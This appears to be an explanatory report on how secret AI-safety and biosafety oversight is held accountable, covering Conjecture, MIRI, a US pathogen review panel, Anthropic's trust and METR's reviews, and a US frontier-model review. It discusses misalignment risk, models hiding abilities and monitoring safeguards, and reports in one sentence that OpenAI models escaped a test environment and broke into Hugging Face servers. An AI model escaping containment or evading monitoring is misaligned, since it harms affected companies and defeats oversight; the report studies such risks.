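Outsiders had a say only when Conjecture wanted to make a private project public. The published policy suggested four well-known safety researchers for this role, none of whom had confirmed. They could have blocked a dangerous release, but could not have made Conjecture release something it had no good reason to hide.

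Conjecture designed the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left the problem of spies for later. It also removed its computer security procedures from the published version. More fundamentally, the policy did only part of an oversight body's job, because it covered who could know about a project but not whether the project should go ahead.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) criticised the policy for letting the coordinator sort information at their discretion and for not holding the coordinator accountable for mistakes. The first criticism is slightly unfair, since the policy gave five examples of hazardous information and made secrecy the default. The second seems right. Leahy could dismiss an employee for a deliberate leak, and a deputy would judge Leahy if he were accused of one, but nobody was responsible for checking whether he put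 projects at the right level. Kembery added that no other AI company had published an explicit policy of this kind.

### What the published rules revealed

Publishing these rules cost Conjecture little because, like the law on wiretaps, they did not reveal what they were being applied to.

The policy also prepared staff for questions at conferences. They could say that Conjecture had secret projects even if they did not work on one. As with a consistent Glomar response, the answer revealed little about the person giving it.

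Readers of Conjecture's published rules learned that it had secrets, or expected to have some. They also learned that Leahy had access to all of them and which three colleagues were next in line, so a spy would know whom to watch. Conjecture did not publish the number of secret projects, which it tried to keep even from its own staff.

Conjecture's first reason for publishing its secrecy rules was accountability, and it wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". Outsiders had no way of seeing a breach, but an employee might see one and could cite the public rule when accusing the company. However, Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which would make some accusations risky.

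It is hard to say how well Conjecture's policy worked, partly because outsiders cannot tell a project that was kept secret from one that never existed. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and write better guidelines for sorting projects, but it does not seem to have published a revised version or a detailed account of how the rules worked in practice. By 2023 it had moved most of its research to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow.

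### Research undisclosed by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had adopted a simpler policy four years earlier. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit.

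Soares worried that nobody could tell in advance which ideas were safe to share. Some are like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations more reliable but no faster. Others are like probability theory, which was central to the invention of systems that recognise cats, even though a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. Theoretical work on controlling AI could turn out to be either kind, and it might take many years to find out which.

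He also thought this worry was slowing his colleagues down, because they avoided lines of thought whose dangers they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. People make the same argument for holding an oversight body's meetings in private. The evidence is weak, though, because it consists of researchers' own impressions, reported by an institute that had already decided in favour of secrecy.

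Soares expected secrecy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, get useful criticism and show donors that its work deserved their money. He explained this at length, so outsiders could argue with MIRI's reasoning. But he did not say who would decide on releases, what test they would apply or how anyone could object, so outsiders could not check any of MIRI's decisions.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed and would no longer be its main focus. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of research, and it has since campaigned for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Much of the undisclosed work remains unpublished. MIRI's admission is easy to believe, since organisations seldom invent failures, but it gave other researchers little to learn from. Outsiders also cannot tell whether more criticism would have exposed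 the problems sooner or whether the work was too hard.

### A committee for every restriction

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of practice under which a named group decides on each restriction and has to answer for it. Both organisations lacked such a group. Safety researchers would normally publish their methods, data and tests, and withholding something would take four steps.

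1. The researchers convene a committee. Its minimum membership is the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject.
2. The committee completes a form that covers who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, whether redaction or limited access would help, how much to withhold and when to reconsider.
3. The members sign an entry in a public log. It gives the kind of material withheld, the basic reason, the level of restriction and the date or condition for reconsidering.
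4. Anyone who thinks that the restriction is too broad or has lasted too long, or that the committee was not independent enough, can demand a review by a fresh committee.

If a company wanted to use the research to justify releasing a model, a standing body that keeps minutes would replace the temporary committee.

Navaie argues that publishing the existence of a restriction and the basic reason for it makes the decision auditable without defeating the restriction. This seems right for a project the public already knows about. Suppose Norbury, the imaginary medicines company, publishes a paper on its model but withholds the prompts that made it design poisons. The log entry would reveal almost nothing beyond what was in the paper. Outsiders could find out whether the outside expert had ever worked for Norbury and whether the date for reconsidering the restriction had passed, whereas MIRI's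 donors had no such information.

They still could not tell whether the committee had judged the danger correctly, because the log would leave out the details of the threat. Anyone who thought the threat did not justify the restriction would have to argue without seeing the analysis. The second committee could presumably read everything, so it would do most of the real auditing, but only half its members would have to be new.

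The argument is much weaker when the project itself is secret. If a specialist in one training technique signed an entry that read "training method withheld", rivals could guess roughly what Norbury had found. Conjecture treated even its interest in a published technique as hazardous information. Convening a new committee for each restriction makes the problem worse, since a standing committee would sign every entry and its signatures wouldn't hint at the subject. The log would also show how many restrictions Norbury had imposed.

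Reviewers can leak too. The smallest committee would share the secret with two more people. By Conjecture's arithmetic, this adds a risk of a leak of about 2% if each person is 99% reliable and about 10% if each is 95% reliable.

The procedure is untested. Navaie has tested only a scoring system for the wider code, on eight papers, and presents the code as a proposal that still needs validation. In a pilot survey in the same paper, none of the ten alignment papers cited an independent test of its main claim, which suggests that outside checks are rare. The sample was small, and one person did all the scoring. Navaie also expects a laboratory that adopted the code alone to fall behind its competitors, so journals, funders or regulators would probably have to require it.

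### The pathogen review

A US government committee has published its review criteria but withheld its reviewers' names. The Department of Health and Human Services created the committee in December 2017 to review proposals for some of the most dangerous experiments it funds, which take a pathogen that could already cause a pandemic and make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government had paused funding for much of this work in 2014.

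An agency considering funding such an experiment had to refer it to the group. The reviewers judged it against eight published criteria and gave the agency non-binding advice. The department listed the subjects the group had to cover, from biosafety to ethics, but did not name the members or say which of its agencies they came from.

The first two projects came up for review in 2018. Both involved H5N1 bird flu, at laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands that had made the virus spread between ferrets, causing an international controversy in 2011. According to the *Research Reviews* page of ASPR, which coordinates the group, the reviewers found both projects acceptable with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. They also concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. The funding agency released the money in 2019.

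The department had not announced the approvals. The public learned of them from the journal *Science*, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. In the *Washington Post*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Tom Inglesby doubted that the experiments should happen at all and objected that outsiders could not judge how the government had weighed the benefits against the risk of a pandemic. Officials soon published descriptions of both projects, but not the risk reviews.

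Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), faced the same secrecy. Its 2023 report, *High-Risk Research*, found that the lack of information about the group's members made it hard to assess whether they had the right expertise.

The group's chair told the auditors that anonymity protected members' privacy and the integrity of the review. Other officials said that agency staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in this kind of research. Officials said they withheld the reviews to protect applicants' intellectual property and allow candid criticism of proposals. GAO accepted that some details were sensitive, but noted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's main research funder, publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers. GAO recommended publishing similar information about this group.

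The auditors also found that the group could examine only what a funding agency sent it, a weakness that naming the reviewers would not have fixed. Agencies had to refer work they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen, but nobody had defined the phrase. By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three became acceptable after changes, and the fourth was not funded. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on a government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most of these probably did not need the group's review, but outsiders could not check this.

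By December 2025 the department had still not followed the 2023 advice, and it never named the officials who reviewed the most dangerous work. NIH, meanwhile, had made local oversight much more open. Since June 2025 it has expected the institutions it funds to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, which review genetic experiments, and it publishes the committees' membership lists itself.

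The government has since restricted the research itself. NIH suspended funding for it in June 2025, after an executive order from President Trump. In July 2026, a new policy banned federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a new government board will review proposals that may fall under the ban and advise the funding agencies. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

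NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* promises strong transparency measures. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The ban may leave fewer experiments to approve, but the board still has to interpret it, and researchers will want to know how it does so.

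### Whether to name the reviewers

Protecting members from threats is a better reason for anonymity than protecting candour, because a body can publish its members' names and still protect candour by withholding what each of them said. But anonymity may not prevent threats. The department's staff received threats over their "perceived" involvement, and people who cannot identify the reviewers may guess wrongly and threaten someone else.

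Publishing members' names lets outsiders check for missing expertise and for conflicts of interest, like the one on DeepMind's board. Navaie proposes that members sign every decision, to give them a reason to be careful and give challengers someone to argue with. Signing could be too much to ask of people whose work attracts threats.

An oversight body could instead name a large pool of reviewers without saying who handled which case, much as the surveillance court lists the advocates it can call on. If Norbury drew its committee from 30 named chemists, biologists and computer scientists, the presence of one toxicologist on the list would hardly suggest that a case involved a poison, and reporters could still look into everyone's interests. But no individual would have to answer publicly for a particular decision.

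If naming even a pool of reviewers would put people in danger, the body could publish the reviewers' qualifications and give their names to an independent auditor. The health department apparently did not share even that much with the GAO.

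## Anthropic: a trust with unpublished terms and an outside review with withheld evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has named the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023 but has not published the agreement that sets out their powers. Outsiders could look into the trustees' backgrounds, unlike those of the pathogen reviewers, but had to guess how much the trustees could do.

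### How the trust chooses directors

At most companies the stockholders elect a board of directors, which hires and supervises the chief executive. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it had created Class T stock and given it to a trust run by five people with no financial stake in the company. The stock let the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number would rise as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years.

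The trust influences Anthropic mainly through the directors it chooses, and cannot halt a project itself. As an example, Anthropic said the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize getting to market quickly. The company must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the business.

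Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it, so stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. The required supermajorities, for which Anthropic gave no figures, would grow with the trust's power. The trust's outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but the agreement itself stayed private.

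### The argument that the trust might be powerless

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, argued that everything Anthropic had published was consistent with a trust that stockholders could overrule whenever they liked. Nobody could judge this power without knowing how large a supermajority it required. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to use it by themselves. Even if they never did, the threat could stop the trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked.

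The website listed two other concerns. One clause allowed the company and some long-standing stockholders to "enforce" the trust agreement, but it was unclear what that meant. The news site Vox had reported that the trust would elect a director in autumn 2023, and Anthropic had not said whether this had happened.

AI Lab Watch could not see how publishing a percentage would hurt Anthropic unless the percentage looked bad. This inference from Anthropic's silence has some force, because a voting threshold reveals nothing about how to build a model. But companies also keep contracts private for ordinary reasons, such as their lawyers' habits or promises to investors.

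One reader went further in a reply to the post, arguing that people should expect a new governance structure to be mediocre until the company proves otherwise, because few structures work very well and outsiders usually find it hard to tell which ones do. AI Lab Watch had suggested that the company could easily supply some proof by letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion of it.

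Anthropic did not publish the agreement, but it answered some of the questions. Within days it announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, to the board. It also said that the trust would be able to fill two of the five seats from July 2024 and three from November. It said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority. The enforcement clause appears to be a normal feature of Delaware trusts that matters only if the trustees break the rules.

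Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where anyone can obtain a company's charter from the state, and an outside researcher did so in 2024. Changing the charter's provisions on the trust required a stockholder vote and the approval of 75% of the directors. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, its appointees could block a change.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, part of a largely machine-made reference site, lists the threshold for one route to the stockholder vote as 75% of certain voting shares, rising to 85% a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. At least some of the numbers Anthropic had left out of its announcement were therefore on file with the State of Delaware. But the charter could not rule out other ways around the trustees, because the unpublished agreement might contain some.

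### What the filing to go public revealed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell buyers who controls it. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 described five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with a single share | Who fills most of the board's seats |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with a single share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors |
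| A | The public, along with the founders | The other 49.9% of that vote |
| E | Employees | Certain specified protections |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

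The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They give advice and choose most of the people who supervise the managers. The 50.1% does not let the founders outvote the trust on its own board seats, because those seats are not part of the same vote.

The founders may still have a way to overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. After reading the October filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees. If he is right, they are now much better placed to do so than outside investors, who hold less than half the ordinary vote.

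It is still unclear whether the trust agreement itself is public. US rules require a company going public to file its charter and certain important contracts, so the agreement could be among the attachments. A description of the trust's powers in a filing is more reliable than one on the company's website, because investors can sue if the filing is misleading. But the description is still a summary, and AI Lab Watch's complaint was about the agreement's exact wording.

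### Which suspicions were right

AI Lab Watch was right that other people could overrule the trust and that the details of how mattered. Its specific worry about Amazon and Google was misplaced, at least by 2026, because their shares mostly carry no votes. It also seems to have read too much into the missing percentages. A threshold of 75% or 85% is high, and publishing it in 2023 would have made Anthropic look better.

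Anthropic created the founders' 50.1% share for the public offering, so nobody in 2024 could have deduced it from the company's silence. A body's published terms are only as reliable as the rules for changing them, and AI Lab Watch most wanted to see those rules.

Empty seats also weakened the trust. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and neither had a successor by the end of May. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, well over a year after the trust gained the right to choose one. Kreps stepped down the next month, leaving the trust's appointees with three of six seats, by one outside count.

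Outsiders noticed these gaps because Anthropic published the names. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but by October he was no longer a trustee. The four trustees then were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and is the only one left from 2023; the security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought they looked suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety. In 2023 Anthropic had promised expertise in AI safety, and readers can check the list against that promise without seeing confidential documents.

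Publishing the agreement would not show whether the trustees would use their power against the founders' wishes. No publicly known dispute has tested this.

### The review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic also publishes long, partly redacted reports on the risks from its models. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with aims its developers did not intend could do catastrophic harm while working on something important.

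Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities or to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. The public can follow this argument but cannot see all the evidence for it. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but this is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

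Three staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, wrote an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on what Anthropic had written, much like a surveillance court judge who has only the government's application to read.

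They published their verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

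The reasons for this verdict matter more than the verdict itself. If the risk is low because the models cannot do much, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards keep working. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues also told readers that the withheld examples had lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring below what the public evidence supported. They could say this without revealing the examples because they reported only the direction in which their opinion had changed. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review but removed nothing.

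Without the statement, even careful readers of the public report would have misjudged the missing passages, because they could not have known that these were less favourable to Anthropic than the printed ones. Readers still cannot tell how much less favourable the passages were, or whether they would have reacted to the examples as METR did.

### Trusting a reviewer who has seen the evidence

When a named reviewer publishes a verdict on confidential evidence, readers can't check the evidence, so to accept the verdict they have to trust the reviewer. They should trust an endorsement less the more often the reviewer would endorse a claim that was wrong.

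In an invented example, AI companies make 200 claims that a risk is low, and half of them are justified. A reviewer with full access endorses 90 of the 100 justified claims and 20 of the 100 unjustified ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that a claim is justified from 50% to 90 in 110, or about 82%. If the reviewer depends on the companies' goodwill and endorses the same 90 justified claims but 60 unjustified ones, an endorsement raises the chance only to 90 in 150, or 60%. Readers therefore need to know about the reviewer's situation as well as the reviewer's opinion.

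Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR is a nonprofit that asks the public for donations. However, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

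That standard may be too strict for a field with so few experts, many of whom know each other. METR's disclosure at least lets readers allow for the problem. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The outside advocates at the surveillance court also read secret evidence, but the law establishes their role.

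METR did not have the freedom to publish a negative verdict in the October review, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. A veto can hide bad verdicts, and a reviewer may soften a report to avoid being blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after comments from Anthropic, including some to their methods, but did not change any conclusion. Their criticisms are the most believable part of the review, because Anthropic could have suppressed them and did not. Anthropic's decision to let them publish their agreement with it is less informative, because any company would have done that.

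METR's record supports the same conclusion. In October 2025 it largely agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage by earlier models. The following May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see the criticism that had prompted the changes. A few published criticisms do not prove that Anthropic would allow a much more damaging one to be published.

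METR begins each review with a statement about redactions, which addresses the kind of suspicion that journalists had of DeepMind's health panel. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### More access and more redactions

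Five days before the October review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for later ones. Six METR employees would work in its offices with much the same access as its own staff. According to Boero's French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they could publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

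After this closer look, METR published two documents on 5 November. One measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the other reviewed the part of the August risk report that covered the same subject.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research automation reviews, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | The internal risk report alone | The internal report and extensive other non-public data |
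| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| What could Anthropic redact? | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| What did it redact? | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up |
| What did METR disclose about redactions? | That there were none | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |

The October review was published in full, although its terms were worse. In November, METR had more freedom to publish its opinion but was less able to explain it, probably because a reviewer who sees more of a company's secrets has more to leave out. DeepMind's health reviewers, by contrast, had complete freedom to publish but could not see some of the parent company's secrets.

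METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, much like the lists of withheld documents that US agencies give to courts. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, including a partial disagreement with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

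Anthropic said the redactions in the speed-up assessment were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions could slow a dangerous race or just protect a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell which was the reason for a particular redaction. A reviewer who has seen the missing passages could tell, so it would help if METR regularly said whether it thought each major redaction was necessary.

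A deeper objection to relying on any reviewer's judgement is that auditing normally assumes settled standards, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). When a financial auditor approves accounts, other accountants know roughly what the auditor checked. METR's reviewers have to decide for themselves what the evidence means, and if they cannot show that evidence to other researchers, the field will be slower to develop shared standards.

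METR's own experience supports Cotra's point. It wrote in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Even a reader who fully trusts METR's honesty therefore has reason to wonder whether another expert would have reached the same verdict.

A second reviewer with the same access could help to answer this without making the evidence public. If two reviewers worked separately and disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. If they agreed, the verdict would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. Anthropic has begun working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is less clear, because it helps businesses adopt AI and, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on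 embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay them.

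## The US review of frontier models in 2026: a known process with unpublished rules

Readers of METR's reviews know who wrote them, what the reviewers saw and whether Anthropic could block publication. The US government also reviews frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, before companies release them. President Trump set up this review in a public order on 2 June 2026. Officials finished its rules two months later and showed them to a group of companies, but refused to publish them.

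### Executive Order 14409

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to do two things about frontier models.

One task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to test how good a model is at cyber operations such as breaking into computer networks. Officials also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge of the decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

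The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as the period before its public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, the partners could get it on 31 March and the public later.

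This section of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Officials can advise a company against releasing a model, but the section gives them no power to stop the release.

The order explicitly classifies only the benchmarking process. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether the threshold for coverage is classified too, although Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is. The order neither classifies the framework or the names of the trusted partners nor requires officials to publish them. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk using public criteria.

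### Government pressure before the framework

The government started intervening before it had a framework. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued to obtain the framework, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

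At first, only organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5. The government did not name the organisations or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June.

Other companies cooperated without a public order. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later in July, Google said it had given officials early access to one of its models.

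These events make the word "voluntary" less convincing. The order's bar on licensing restricts officials only under that section, so it would not prevent another export-control directive. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect other companies' compliance.

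The same order led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws, so some of its work has to be secret. But the announcement left out which companies were taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority.

An official said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire. The law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy argues that the law does not authorise the government to run a clearinghouse, and that Congress could not sensibly decide whether to renew it without knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked.

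### What leaked

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready on time. Asked why it had not been published, the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft of the rules. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies could not scan or photograph it, and in September they were still relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

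Much of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August that a covered model was a closed model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Another source said the government was in effect telling developers "you know what I mean".

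This vagueness is odd because the order makes coverage depend on a measured threshold. The classified tests may be more precise, but a developer without access to them would still have to ask the government whether its model was covered.

According to the leaks, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) noted that the limits on employee access would affect companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals for overseeing AI had overlooked. Some of the framework's critics might have welcomed this rule if the government had published it.

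Officials told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which could be too late to prevent accidents during development. In July, OpenAI models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The final framework contained no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

The review also excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, including leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. One practical reason is that a US agency cannot control a model after the public has downloaded it. A voluntary American process would also have little influence over Chinese developers. But an American company could submit an open model for review before releasing it.

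Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia staff had joined the meetings and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump the week before. Neither fact shows that Nvidia influenced the exclusion, but officials could have answered that obvious suspicion by publishing their reasons.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

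On 7 August Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved in each and the legal authority for both. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked the agencies to list and justify anything they withheld.

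The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". By the end of August no agency had produced a document, and on 1 September Protect Democracy sued. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and release what they could by the end of the month (Protect Democracy, 2026).

In its complaint, the group said it wanted the rules for taking part and for deciding who got access, not classified information, the benchmarks or the thresholds. It argued that without these rules, Congress could not oversee the programme, courts could not review decisions they could not identify, and companies left out could not find out why.

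Protect Democracy also said that a slow answer would be nearly worthless, because developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months. It contrasted the government's secrecy with the public reporting on the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published an independent investigation.

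Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) conceded that courts do not often order agencies to hurry in FOIA cases. But it cited several exceptions in which, without an order, the records would have arrived too late to inform a public debate. In one, from 2006, the records concerned the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, and Congress was holding hearings on the subject.

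Its argument about timing is stronger than its claim that the government was already deciding which models companies could release. The government had decided this for Anthropic in June, but under a different power, and the order says the framework is voluntary. The missing documents might have clarified whether companies can really refuse.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reply, dated 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

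| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a ban on disclosure in another law, and privilege for internal discussions and advice |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, another law, and confidential business information |

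An agreement to narrow a request does not by itself stop an agency from claiming exemptions, though The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the refusal came "despite" the September agreement.

The government admitted that it had the records and listed them in what lawyers call a Vaughn index, so this was not a Glomar response. The list showed that the framework was seven pages long, too short to contain much detail, which is consistent with the leaks about undefined terms. It also showed that the government was approving trusted partners at least five weeks before it finished the framework. The only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft order written before Trump signed the final one. The list included no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

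The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. FOIA's national security exemption is for properly classified information, and the letter said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Perhaps the official was wrong, or the government classified the framework later. If it was classified when officials showed it to the companies, everyone who saw it should have had clearance.

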